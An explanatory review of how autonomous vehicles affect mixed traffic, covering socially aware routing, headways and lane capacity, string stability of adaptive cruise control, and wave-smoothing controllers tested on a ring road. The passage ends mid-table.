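# Socially aware autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic: effects on travel times, fairness and stability

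## Mixed traffic and how its effects are measured

Mixed traffic is traffic in which autonomous vehicles (AVs) share the road with human-driven vehicles. Software controls an AV's driving, its route or both, while a person controls both in a human-driven vehicle. Researchers describe the mixture by its penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are AVs. AVs affect other people's journeys through the gaps they keep, how they brake and merge, the routes they take and the trips they add. A socially aware AV has an objective that gives some weight to other road users' travel time or the smoothness of their journeys. The limiting case is an altruistic AV, which minimizes everyone's total travel time and gives no special weight to its own. The usual alternative in the literature is a selfish AV, which minimizes only its own travel time.

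### What counts as automated

Studies of mixed traffic cover vehicles that have little in common. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 automation, meaning the car can steer and control its speed but the driver has to supervise. Ten years earlier the share was below 1%. The most common version combines lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap from the car ahead. It works mainly on highways. The software controls the gap and the braking, while the driver chooses the route and whether to turn the system on. Findings about these cars concern how one vehicle follows another, and they apply to driverless cars only to the extent that driverless cars follow other vehicles in the same way.

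Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are Level 4. Their software does all the driving within a fixed area, typically one city. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must retake control on request. Level 3 remains very rare, and Mercedes-Benz, the first company to sell it, dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026.

In a centrally routed fleet, one operator assigns routes to many vehicles and can delay one of them to save time elsewhere. This does not require automated driving, since a delivery company could do it with human drivers who follow instructions. Robotaxis are the obvious candidates because companies already run them as centralised fleets, but those companies do not necessarily spread their cars over the streets for the public's benefit. In routing simulations, the "AV" is often just an agent that picks one route from a short list.

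### Private time and social cost

Traffic engineers describe a road by a function t(x), the time each vehicle needs when x vehicles use the road in the same period. Everyone's time together comes to x·t(x). One more vehicle raises that total by

t(x) + x·t′(x)

where t′(x) is the rate at which the trip lengthens as vehicles join. The first term is the newcomer's own trip. The second is the delay to everybody else, a small slowdown multiplied by many vehicles. Economists often give the name "marginal cost" to the whole sum. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, reserve it for the second term, the extra travel time that one vehicle's presence imposes on all others. The narrower usage is the handier one, because drivers feel the first term anyway.

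If the travel time on a road is t = 10 + x/10 minutes, where x is the number of vehicles, then with 100 vehicles each trip takes 20 minutes. Each vehicle also lengthens every other trip by a tenth of a minute, which adds up to about 10 minutes across the other vehicles. Each trip therefore adds about 30 minutes to total travel time, including the driver's own 20.

On real roads, delay usually climbs more steeply than this straight line. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) uses a standard curve from the US Bureau of Public Roads, t(x) = t₀·[1 + a·(x/C)^k], where t₀ is the time on an empty road, C is the road's capacity, a is a constant and k is a whole number from 1 to 4. Differentiating the curve shows that the total delay a driver adds for others is k times the driver's own delay from congestion. In the example k is 1, so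 a driver who loses 10 minutes adds 10 minutes in total to the other drivers' travel times. If k were 4, the same driver would add 40 minutes.

AVs affect the formula through the capacity C. If their software keeps a shorter headway (the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point) than human drivers do, more of them can pass in a given time, so a road's capacity depends on its share of AVs. Such an AV would also have a lower marginal cost than a human-driven vehicle in the same place.

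Drivers who consider only their own travel time, t(x), tend towards a user equilibrium, a pattern of route choices in which no driver can save time by switching routes alone. Many papers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. All the routes in use between two places then take equally long. People misjudge travel times and have habits, so simulations often use the stochastic user equilibrium, a looser version in which no driver believes that switching would help. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. In this pattern, the routes in use between two places have equal social cost, t + x·t′, but their travel times may differ.

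Suppose the 100 drivers in the example also have a bypass that always takes 25 minutes. At the user equilibrium, nobody uses it because the main road takes 20 minutes, and the total travel time is 2,000 minutes. The system optimum sends 25 vehicles round the bypass. The other 75 then need 17.5 minutes each, and the total falls to 1,937.5 minutes. The optimum saves about 3% of total travel time, but a quarter of the drivers travel five minutes longer than at the user equilibrium.

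Under socially aware routing, each vehicle minimizes its own travel time plus β times its marginal cost. Setting β to 0 gives the selfish AV, and setting it to 1 gives the altruistic one. When everyone is on the main road, the software compares 20 + 10β minutes for that road with 25 for the bypass, and takes the bypass once β exceeds 0.5. No such formula is available for a real street network, so Psarou and colleagues estimate the marginal cost by rerunning a traffic simulation with one AV removed. They then use this estimate to train the routing software.

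### Travel time, equity and two kinds of stability

If ten of the 100 vehicles are altruistic AVs (a penetration rate of 10%), all ten take the bypass, and no human driver has a reason to follow them.

| Pattern | Main road | Bypass | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 100 vehicles, 20 min each | none | 2,000 min |
| Ten altruistic AVs | 90 vehicles, 19 min each | 10 vehicles, 25 min each | 1,960 min |
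| System optimum | 75 vehicles, 17.5 min each | 25 vehicles, 25 min each | 1,937.5 min |

The average travel time falls by 24 seconds, but while each human driver saves a minute, each AV takes five minutes longer. Because the average hides this difference, travel time needs separate figures for AVs, for human drivers and for the whole system. Effects also need not grow in proportion to the penetration rate. In this case, the first ten vehicles produce almost two thirds of the possible saving. A larger share of AVs can even increase total delay, as it does in theoretical networks constructed by Mehr and Horowitz, although every AV in them takes up less road than the vehicle it replaces.

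The measured effects also depend on the baseline. In the simulations of Psarou and colleagues, the city starts out entirely human. Simulated drivers commute day after day, revising their expectations of each route until their behaviour settles. Some of them then switch to AVs, which keep the same origin, destination and departure time. With 40% AVs on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany, selfish routing lengthened the other vehicles' trips by 1.7% relative to the all-human baseline, and socially aware routing by 1.1%. Comparing AVs with human drivers on the same day would show which group has the advantage now, but not whether the human drivers were worse off than before. Outside a simulation, a clean before-and-after comparison is hard to make because people who hail robotaxis do not make the same trips as people who drive.

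Equity concerns how these gains and losses are distributed, both between AV passengers and human drivers and among drivers who live in different places. An average loss of 1.7% on a 20-minute trip is about 20 seconds each if everyone shares it equally, but more than three minutes each if a tenth of the drivers bear all of it.

Stability has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. On a single road, it concerns how speed disturbances develop over seconds and minutes. If each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead, traffic farther back eventually stops. This creates a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along the road, often without an accident or bottleneck to cause it. A line of vehicles has string stability if such a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car.

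In route choice, stability concerns whether the pattern of choices settles from one day to the next. In a version of the example where the bypass takes 15 minutes, everyone takes whichever road was faster the day before. If all 100 vehicles start on the main road, they need 20 minutes, so the next day they all take the bypass. The main road, now empty, would have taken 10 minutes, so on the third day they all return to it. The drivers keep switching and never reach the user equilibrium, in which 50 vehicles use each road and every trip takes 15 minutes. Real drivers differ in habit and patience, so they are less likely to all switch at once. A fleet that runs a single routing rule may lack that variety unless its designers build it in.

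Stable route choices do not guarantee stable traffic flow, or vice versa: commuters may keep to the same routes and still meet stop-and-go waves every morning, or traffic may flow smoothly while drivers keep changing roads. Mehr and Horowitz therefore treat how AVs damp these waves as a separate topic from their own work on equilibrium. They also found that when capacity depends on the share of AVs, a network can have many route-choice equilibria. In one small symmetric network, the flow on a given road could be anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25 units without giving any driver a reason to switch routes, so a planner who knows that route choices will settle cannot predict from that alone how much traffic each road will carry.

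Simulations can also hide this kind of instability. Psarou and colleagues switch off human learning once the AVs arrive, and each simulated driver keeps drawing routes from habits formed earlier. This isolates the effect of the AVs' choices, but the human drivers cannot respond to the AVs, so the 1.7% and 1.1% figures describe a city before its drivers have adapted.

### How many AVs are on the road

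According to the IEA, the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled during 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in about 20 cities. The market research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 at the end of that year (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*), so the 2025 fleet size is uncertain by about a fifth. The fleet was well above either figure by late October 2026, when the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES reported nearly 6,000 robotaxis in 14 US cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones (*美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元*, 2026).

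Two operators make up more than half of that, though any count goes out of date within months. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 vehicles on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

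These fleets are tiny compared with all traffic. *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives 298 million registered vehicles in the United States in 2024. Robotaxis are therefore about one vehicle in 50,000, or 0.002%. *Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, gives 6.9 people per car worldwide in 2025. That implies nearly 1.2 billion cars, of which the American and Chinese robotaxis are about 0.001%.

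Vehicle counts understate robotaxis' share of traffic, because each robotaxi works most of the day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to report that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The state has 0.79 registered vehicles per resident, or about 31 million. If each covers the national average of 11,071 miles a year, they drive about 86 billion miles a quarter, and Waymo accounts for about 0.04% of the state's traffic. A Bloomberg breakdown, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, lists over 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco region and over 900 in Los Angeles, out of at least 3,800 nationwide. On those figures, each Californian robotaxi covers around 60,000 miles a year, more than five times the American average. Because the cars are concentrated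 in these areas, their share of traffic in central San Francisco must be well above 0.04%. But even if Waymo had 20,000 vehicles, all in California, they would account for under half a percent of the state's traffic.

Autonomous vehicles may reach higher shares of traffic in a few cities first. The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035, mostly in 40 to 80 cities, or roughly 9,000 to 75,000 per city. Because each robotaxi drives as many miles as several private cars, robotaxis could conceivably make up a tenth of a city's traffic at the upper end of that range.

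The situation is different for cars with automated speed control. If Level 2 systems' share of new car sales in the United States rose steadily over ten years to one half, the worldwide figure, then given the age of American vehicles, roughly one in seven now has such a system. This is a rough guess, and drivers use the system only some of the time, but researchers can now observe automated following on ordinary highways at shares large enough to matter.

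At present shares, the effects of driverless cars on traffic would be too small to detect, so most results at penetration rates of 10% or more come from theory and simulation. If the 1.7% loss in the Ingolstadt simulation shrank in proportion to the number of AVs, a share of 0.04% would add a fiftieth of a second to a 20-minute trip, far less than the effect of a rain shower. For car-following, experimenters can raise the share artificially on a test track, or on one stretch of highway for an hour, because a braking wave forms and dissolves within a small group of vehicles. Route choice is harder to test this way because it involves a whole street network and drivers take days or weeks to adjust. An experiment at 40% would need two fifths of a city's vehicles to take their routes from software for that long.

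## Following distances, road capacity and stop-and-go waves

Even an AV that never changes lane or route affects traffic through the way it follows the car ahead. The gap it keeps helps determine how many vehicles a lane can carry. Its response when the car ahead slows determines whether the slowdown grows or fades behind it. An AV can increase capacity and still amplify slowdowns, or the reverse.

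### Headways and capacity

If a vehicle passes a point on a lane every h seconds on average, the mean headway is h and 3,600/h vehicles pass in an hour. Capacity is the highest flow the lane can sustain, so it equals 3,600 divided by the shortest mean headway vehicles keep in steady traffic. A mean headway of 1.5 seconds gives a capacity of 2,400 vehicles an hour.

In mixed traffic the mean covers four kinds of pair, because a vehicle may keep one headway behind an AV and another behind a human driver. With a penetration rate p and vehicles in random order,

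h̄ = (1 − p)²·h(HH) + p(1 − p)·h(HA) + p(1 − p)·h(AH) + p²·h(AA)

The first letter in each bracket stands for the follower and the second for the leader (H for human, A for AV).

The following values are illustrative. Human drivers keep 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. An AV keeps 2.0 seconds behind a human driver, whose braking it cannot predict, and 0.8 seconds behind another AV, which signals its braking by radio. If AVs make up a share p of traffic and the vehicles are randomly ordered, the mean headway is 1.5 + 0.5p − 1.2p² seconds. Capacity falls from 2,400 vehicles an hour with no AVs to about 2,320 at 20% AVs, then rises to 2,480 at 50% and 4,500 at 100%.

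Capacity dips because, when AVs make up 20% of traffic, four out of five AVs are behind a human driver and keep the long headway. Only 4% of all pairs of successive vehicles are two AVs. Capacity is lowest at an AV share of about 21% and returns to its starting level at 42%. In practice, people may follow AVs more closely than they follow each other, which would make the dip shallower.

The order of the vehicles also matters. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) describe it in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* with a clustering intensity O. The chance that the vehicle behind an AV is also an AV is p + O(1 − p), so the order is random when O = 0. AVs bunch together when O is positive and tend to alternate with human-driven vehicles when it is negative. The table adds a clustered case with O = 0.5 and a case in which AVs have no radio link and stay 2.0 seconds behind any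 vehicle.

| Share of AVs | Radio link, random order | Radio link, clustered | No radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 2,320 | 2,470 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 2,480 | 2,770 | 2,060 |
| 100% | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1,800 |

Clustering the AVs turns the capacity loss at a 20% AV share into a small gain. Without the radio link, capacity keeps falling as the AV share rises, so the headway between two AVs largely determines whether automation adds capacity.

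Engineers call the linked version cooperative adaptive cruise control. In a simulation of electric cars, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) achieved stable following at a time gap of 0.5 seconds, but not at 0.2. It cites earlier work in which the shortest stable gap was 0.6 to 1.5 seconds. Unlike a time gap, headway includes the length of the car and the space it would leave at a standstill, which together add about a quarter of a second at 30 metres per second. A gap of 0.5 seconds therefore means a headway of roughly 0.75, close to the 0.8 in the example. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, cites an estimate of about 4,000 vehicles an hour per lane if every car has the cooperative system. According to the same research, ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which relies on the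 car's own sensors, would not meaningfully change capacity.

With ordinary ACC, the driver picks the gap from a few settings, and this choice strongly affects road capacity. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* For a full-size sedan, they estimated a time gap of 0.82 seconds at the closest setting and 2.05 at the farthest. If each car is five metres long and travels at 50 mph, a lane of these sedans would carry about 2,570 vehicles an hour at the closest setting and 1,420 at the farthest.

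Road studies suggest that adaptive cruise control (ACC), as drivers actually use it, lengthens headways. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) review two of these studies in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. In a 2008 study, Viti and colleagues followed 20 Volkswagen Passats for six months and found that headways were longer on average with ACC on, but varied less. In a 2017 study with only eight participants, Schakel and colleagues found that headways were longer with ACC than in human driving when the road was near saturation.

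The longer spacing also lengthens queues in congestion, because the same number of cars takes up more road. In *Impacts of Adaptive Cruise Control on Urban Congestion*, Lapardhaja (2023) measured cars on ordinary roads and a highway, and found that at a given speed, congested traffic with many ACC users tends to be less dense than manually driven traffic. On a city street with closely spaced junctions, the longer queue is more likely to block the junction behind.

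### How disturbances grow or fade along a line

The standard measure of a vehicle's response to the car ahead is its gain. If the speed of the car ahead varies by 1 km/h around its average and the follower's speed varies by 1.05 km/h, the follower's gain is 1.05. The gain depends on the frequency of the disturbance, ω (in radians per second, so a full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds), so the same car may damp the effect of brief braking and amplify a speed change that takes a minute. A line of identical vehicles is string stable if their gain is no more than 1 at every frequency.

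Each follower's speed change is the disturbance that the next one faces, so the gains multiply:

G(ω) = g₁(ω)·g₂(ω)· … ·gₙ(ω)

Twenty human drivers with a gain of 1.05 turn a dip of 5 km/h into one of about 13 km/h. Suppose an AV has a gain of 0.8 at the same frequency. Four human drivers and one AV together have a gain of 1.05⁴ × 0.8 = 0.97, so the disturbance shrinks. With five human drivers the product is 1.02, and it grows. One AV therefore offsets four human drivers but not five. In a long line, the break-even share of AVs is

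p* = ln g(H) / [ln g(H) − ln g(A)]

which is 18% for these gains.

The positions of AVs in a line of traffic can matter, even though the linear calculation gives the same product whatever the order of the factors. A long run of human drivers may amplify a disturbance until cars stop, and the linear calculation no longer applies after that. AVs spread along the line can damp the disturbance earlier.

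Whether an AV has a gain below 1 depends on its control rule. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, represent ACC by the rule

acceleration = k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂Δv

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, η the gap at a standstill, τ the desired time gap, v the car's own speed and Δv the leader's speed minus its own. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to an error in its gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to the difference in speed. The gain follows from

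g(ω)² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁τ)²ω²]

It stays at or below 1 for every frequency if

k₂τ + ½k₁τ² ≥ 1

If the rule fails this test, it amplifies the slowest disturbances but damps sufficiently fast ones. A longer time gap τ makes the condition easier to meet but reduces road capacity. A stronger reaction to the leader's speed (a larger k₂) also helps and leaves the steady headway unchanged. The formula leaves out delays in sensing and braking, which make stability harder to achieve.

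### Tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues fitted the car-following rule to data from a 2015 luxury electric car with adaptive cruise control (ACC). The fitted rule was string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings, but in simulation a moderately long line of these cars still damped some disturbances.

The test of the seven 2018 models used the same approach over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A test car followed a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, and Gunter and colleagues estimated the constants, including the sensing delay, from the two cars' speed records. All seven models, from two manufacturers, were unstable at both the closest and farthest following settings. For the full-size sedan, the left side of the condition above is only about 0.29 at the closest setting and 0.37 at the farthest, even ignoring the delay. The longer gap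 helped little because the car reacted half as strongly to differences in speed at that setting.

They then drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a computer-controlled lead car, all at the closest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, an average increase of about 23% per car. A line of identical cars at the closest setting is close to a worst case, since in ordinary traffic most of the cars nearby would be other models or driven by people.

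Later tests broadly agree. In their review, Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test on a Swedish track in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead and amplified its speed changes. Ten cars on a Hungarian track did the same. In an experiment published in 2019, Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven Level 2 cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads. According to the review, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, and other drivers kept cutting in. The reviewers blame the instability on manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. The effect of longer gap settings remains unsettled, as a European database of such tests associates them with stability, whereas Gunter and colleagues found every model unstable even at its longest gap.

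These findings mostly describe cars from 2019 or earlier. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) still classes commercial ACC as string unstable, but it relies on measurements others published in 2019 and 2021. In newer work on electric cars, *Unlocking the Potential Congestion Relief from Electric Vehicles (EVs)* (Lapardhaja, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that instant torque and regenerative braking could let these cars hold shorter headways and pull away from a queue faster. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) likewise suggests that the drawbacks of ACC may not apply to electric cars. An electric motor removes one source of delay, but it cannot make up for a control rule that reacts weakly, since the unstable car from 2015 was also electric.

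Adaptive cruise control (ACC) that links cars by radio has performed better, though in small tests. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Milanés and Shladover in which a line of four cars was unstable with ordinary ACC but stable when the same cars used the cooperative version. Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that cooperative ACC will become widespread soon, because it needs new infrastructure and regulation.

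These results don't show that ACC is worse than human driving. Human driving can also be unstable. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 evenly spaced drivers circle a track, and a jam formed without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do. However, *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed the Swedish track test and found that the ACC cars were unstable, while 87.5% of the gain estimates for manual driving were below 1. The two results for human drivers may differ because of speed and density, since the Swedish test took place on a 5.7 km rural road circuit and Sugiyama's on a small, crowded ring.

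### What recorded AVs do at different speeds

Lyu and colleagues compare human and automated following across a range of speeds. Their main source of AV data combines recordings from self-driving fleets, including Waymo's, with tests of commercial ACC. They collected about 10.7 million four-second clips of one vehicle following another: 3.5 million of a human following a human, 2.7 million of a human following an AV, 2.4 million of an AV following a human, and 2.0 million of an AV following an AV. Many clips overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations.

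The researchers modelled every clip with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. The formula has six parameters, including the desired time gap, the gap at a standstill and the maximum acceleration. A neural network estimated them from the first half of each clip, and the researchers then checked how well the formula reproduced the second half. The typical error was 0.33 metres per second in speed and 0.41 metres in the gap. A second network learned how the parameters vary with speed, headway and type of pair, and supplied realistic values for simulated vehicles. Its values fitted individual clips less closely, with errors of 0.55 metres per second and 0.75 metres, but reproduced the main differences between the four types of pair.

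Averaged over all speeds, the desired time gap was 2.0 seconds for an AV behind a human driver, 1.4 for an AV behind an AV and 1.35 for a human behind a human. These AVs do not coordinate by radio, and their gaps are much longer than the 0.8 seconds in the worked example.

The effect of AVs on flow depended on speed, which the averages do not show. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), AVs kept longer headways than human drivers, so a higher share of AVs reduced the flow. At 20 and 30 metres per second (72 and 108 km/h), AVs kept shorter headways, so a higher share increased it. At the low speed, AVs following human drivers kept the longest headways, so mixing the two types reduced the flow further, as in the worked example, and clustering restored part of it. The roads, rather than the vehicles, may explain some of the difference between speeds, because the high-speed AV recordings come largely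 from highways.

Individual gains were close to 1. Even at 36 km/h, nine out of ten followers had a peak gain below about 1.07. At that speed, between 57% and 67% of followers amplified at least some disturbances, depending on the type of pair. This share fell to between 27% and 53% at 72 km/h and between 14% and 24% at 108 km/h. At the two higher speeds, AVs amplified disturbances more often than human drivers did.

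Lyu and colleagues simulated 100 random lines of 100 vehicles for each combination of AV share and clustering to see how such small gains accumulate. The 95th percentile of the total gain from the first vehicle to the last, a near-worst case, reached about 3.5 at 36 km/h and 1.4 at 72 km/h, and stayed below about 1.05 at 108 km/h. An average gain of only 1.3% per follower is enough to produce a total of 3.5. At the two lower speeds, the highest values generally occurred where AVs were numerous and clustered, because followers that amplify the same frequencies then drive one behind another.

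The typical unstable line amplified only slow disturbances, those with a cycle of about a minute or longer at 36 km/h and longer than about nine minutes at 72 km/h. A short track test with a few cars could therefore miss them.

A third set of simulations put the vehicles on a closed ring and raised the density step by step. With parameters drawn for the two higher speeds, peak flow rose with the share of AVs. Beyond the peak, flow fell more sharply when AVs were numerous and clustered, and once the ring was congested, all-AV traffic had the lowest flow. The AVs' larger gap at a standstill probably contributed, since this gap matters most when traffic is slow. It averaged 4.9 metres between AVs and 2.4 metres between human drivers. In sample runs, stop-and-go waves became more continuous as the AV share rose from 20% to 50% to 80% and clustering increased. Each mixture was run only once, and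 share, clustering and density all changed together, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of the share.

According to these results, AVs increase capacity on a flowing highway but reduce it in a queue, where drivers need it most. Lyu and colleagues recommend that manufacturers improve how AVs respond to the speed of the vehicle ahead instead of lengthening the gap, because a longer gap would reduce capacity and might not stop AVs from amplifying disturbances. They also warn that reserving lanes for AVs would cluster them, which helps only if the AVs damp disturbances at the speeds in those lanes.

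The simulations cover a single lane, without merging or lane changes. Each vehicle keeps its initial parameters throughout a run, even if it goes from highway speed into a jam. In the study's own data, however, following behaviour changes with speed.

The recordings may also misrepresent today's AVs. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared a sister release of one of the Waymo recordings behind the study with driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. Short headways and hard braking were too rare in the public data. When a queue moved off at a green light, the filmed robotaxis crossed about 2 seconds behind the human driver ahead, less than the shortest such headway in the Waymo data, although there were only seven of these cases. The difference could come from Waymo's smoothing of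 the data or from newer driving software, since the public recordings date from before 2021. If the same bias affects the study by Lyu and colleagues, current robotaxis may follow more closely in slow traffic than its results imply.

### How many AVs it takes to steady traffic

Many models predict that a modest share of AVs can suppress stop-and-go waves. Korbmacher and colleagues list several from the early 2000s. In simulations by Treiber and Helbing, 20% of cars with a suitable ACC system almost eliminated congestion, and Davis also found that 20% could suppress jams. Bose and Ioannou reported smoother traffic at 10%. All three assumed ACC that responds well to the car ahead, but later tests of commercial cars did not support this assumption.

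Newer models often let AVs respond to traffic beyond the next car. In *An anisotropic traffic flow model with look-ahead effect for mixed autonomy traffic*, Hui and Zhang (2024) model traffic as a fluid on a 1 km ring. Human drivers adjust to the density where they are, and connected AVs adjust to the average density over the next 100 metres. With 10% AVs, the waves persisted. With 20% they shrank, and with 40%, traffic settled faster. When all vehicles were AVs, looking 100 metres ahead calmed the flow much sooner than looking 15 metres ahead or around the whole ring. The whole-ring view may have done worse because conditions far ahead can have little to do with those a vehicle is about to meet.

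Ciaramaglia, Goatin and Puppo (2025), in *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay*, also use a fluid model on a ring. Their AVs react instantly and see twice as far as human drivers, who react after a delay. They added up all the variation in density over a simulation instead of looking for a threshold. With a simple linear relation between speed and density, the total was lowest at about 70% AVs and slightly higher at 100%. The benefit of AVs was larger when the human delay was longer, and when AVs could keep up full speed in denser traffic than human drivers could.

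Such results depend strongly on the assumed behaviour, as the break-even formula from the gain arithmetic shows. The table gives the share of AVs at which a disturbance stops growing.

| Gain of human drivers | AV gain of 0.8 | AV gain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 8% | 16% |
| 1.05 | 18% | 32% |
| 1.10 | 30% | 47% |

Modest changes in the assumed gains raise the threshold share of AVs from 8% to 47%. If AVs have a gain above 1, as the tested ACC cars do for slow disturbances, no share of them is enough as long as human drivers also amplify disturbances. However, one car with a controller designed to damp stop-and-go waves has done so among about 20 human drivers on a test ring.

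Studies also use different criteria for success. At Hui and Zhang's threshold of 20%, small oscillations remain after 20 simulated minutes, so a stricter criterion would raise the threshold.

They also disagree on whether the arrangement of the AVs matters. Hui and Zhang obtained similar results whether they spread their AVs evenly or put them all in one block, although the waves were larger at first with the block. On a ring, a wave passes every vehicle repeatedly, so AVs in one place can still act on it, whereas on an open road it passes each vehicle once and may already have stopped the cars ahead of the block. Clustering did matter in the open lines of vehicles that Lyu and colleagues simulated. At the two lower speeds, it tended to strengthen the amplification when there were many AVs, because AVs that amplify the same slow disturbances then drove one behind another.

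## Controllers that smooth traffic, and their road tests

A car using ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) often changes speed more than the car ahead does. Researchers have designed other controllers that dampen these speed changes, so that one car smooths the traffic behind it. Such a car counts as a socially aware AV, although in the road tests a person steered and software controlled only the speed.

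### How one car absorbs a wave

Suppose the car ahead alternates between 12 metres per second for 40 seconds and 4 metres per second for 40 seconds. Most drivers speed up and brake with it. A driver who instead holds the average speed of 8 metres per second falls 160 metres further behind during the fast spell and closes that distance during the slow one. Both drivers cover 640 metres in 80 seconds, but the steady driver never brakes. On a single lane, the cars behind can't pass, so they also settle at about 8 metres per second and the wave of braking goes no further.

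The gap to the vehicle ahead works as a buffer, and a controller needs a large one to smooth a long, deep wave. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that some methods need a gap of up to 320 metres, which is often impractical on a real highway because other drivers move into it.

The average speed is also hard to know in advance. A car that drives too slowly lets its gap keep growing and delays everyone behind it, while one that drives too fast catches up with the jam and has to brake. Much of the difference between controllers is in how they estimate this speed.

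### A controller step by step

The controller that Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) describe in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* continually calculates three accelerations and applies the lowest:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

In the formulas below, v is the AV's speed, v_L the speed of the car ahead (the leader), h the gap between them and s₀ a fixed safety distance.

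The safety term starts from the highest speed at which the AV could still avoid a collision if the leader braked as hard as possible:

v_safe = √[2b·(h − s₀ + v_L²/2b_L)]

Here b is the AV's maximum braking rate and b_L is the leader's. The permitted acceleration is k(v_safe − v) plus the rate of change of v_safe, where k is a constant. It falls as the AV's speed v approaches v_safe.

The target term is k(v_target − v), which pulls the AV towards the speed that traffic would have without the wave. If the AV has no information from farther ahead, v_target is the leader's average speed over a period about as long as one wave, plus some extra speed to catch up when the gap has grown too large. If a server supplies traffic data, v_target comes from the server, within limits set by the leader's current speed.

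The anticipation term matters most when the leader brakes. If the leader is slowing at a rate d and there is enough room, the term is

a_anticipate = −v² / [2(h − s₀ + v_L²/2d)]

This is the gentlest braking that would keep the AV from entering the safety distance if the leader kept braking at its current rate until it stopped.

For example, suppose an AV is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres behind a leader that is travelling at 8 and braking at 1 metre per second squared. s₀ is 5 metres, the hardest braking is 6 metres per second squared for both cars, k is 0.5 per second and the target speed is 9 metres per second. The safe speed is then 22 metres per second, so the safety term would allow an acceleration of about 5. The target term is −0.5. The leader needs 32 metres to stop, which gives the AV 67 metres to stop in, so the anticipation term is −0.75. The AV therefore brakes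 at 0.75, a quarter less hard than the leader, and the driver behind meets a milder slowdown.

When the leader pulls away again, the safety and anticipation terms allow the AV to follow, but the target term keeps its speed near 9 metres per second, so the gap reopens before the next wave arrives.

On a bend or a slope, an AV's radar can lose the car ahead. If the controller kept using its last measurements, the AV might settle at a speed below that of traffic and be too far behind for the radar to find the leader again. Hayat and colleagues therefore made the controller add steadily to the last measured gap until the signal returns, so that the AV gradually speeds up.

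### The ring road

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) report the best-known test in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They put 21 cars, and in one experiment 22, on a circular track 260 metres long. They asked the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened, so that the drivers would not smooth the flow themselves. A wave appeared each time after one to three minutes, and one car then changed how it drove.

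In the first experiment, software held a speed chosen by an outside observer and slowed down only when the gap to the car ahead became too short. In the second, a trained driver did the same using the speedometer. In the third, software set its own target speed based on the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

| Control of the one car | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
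|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, speed chosen by an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, speed chosen by an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
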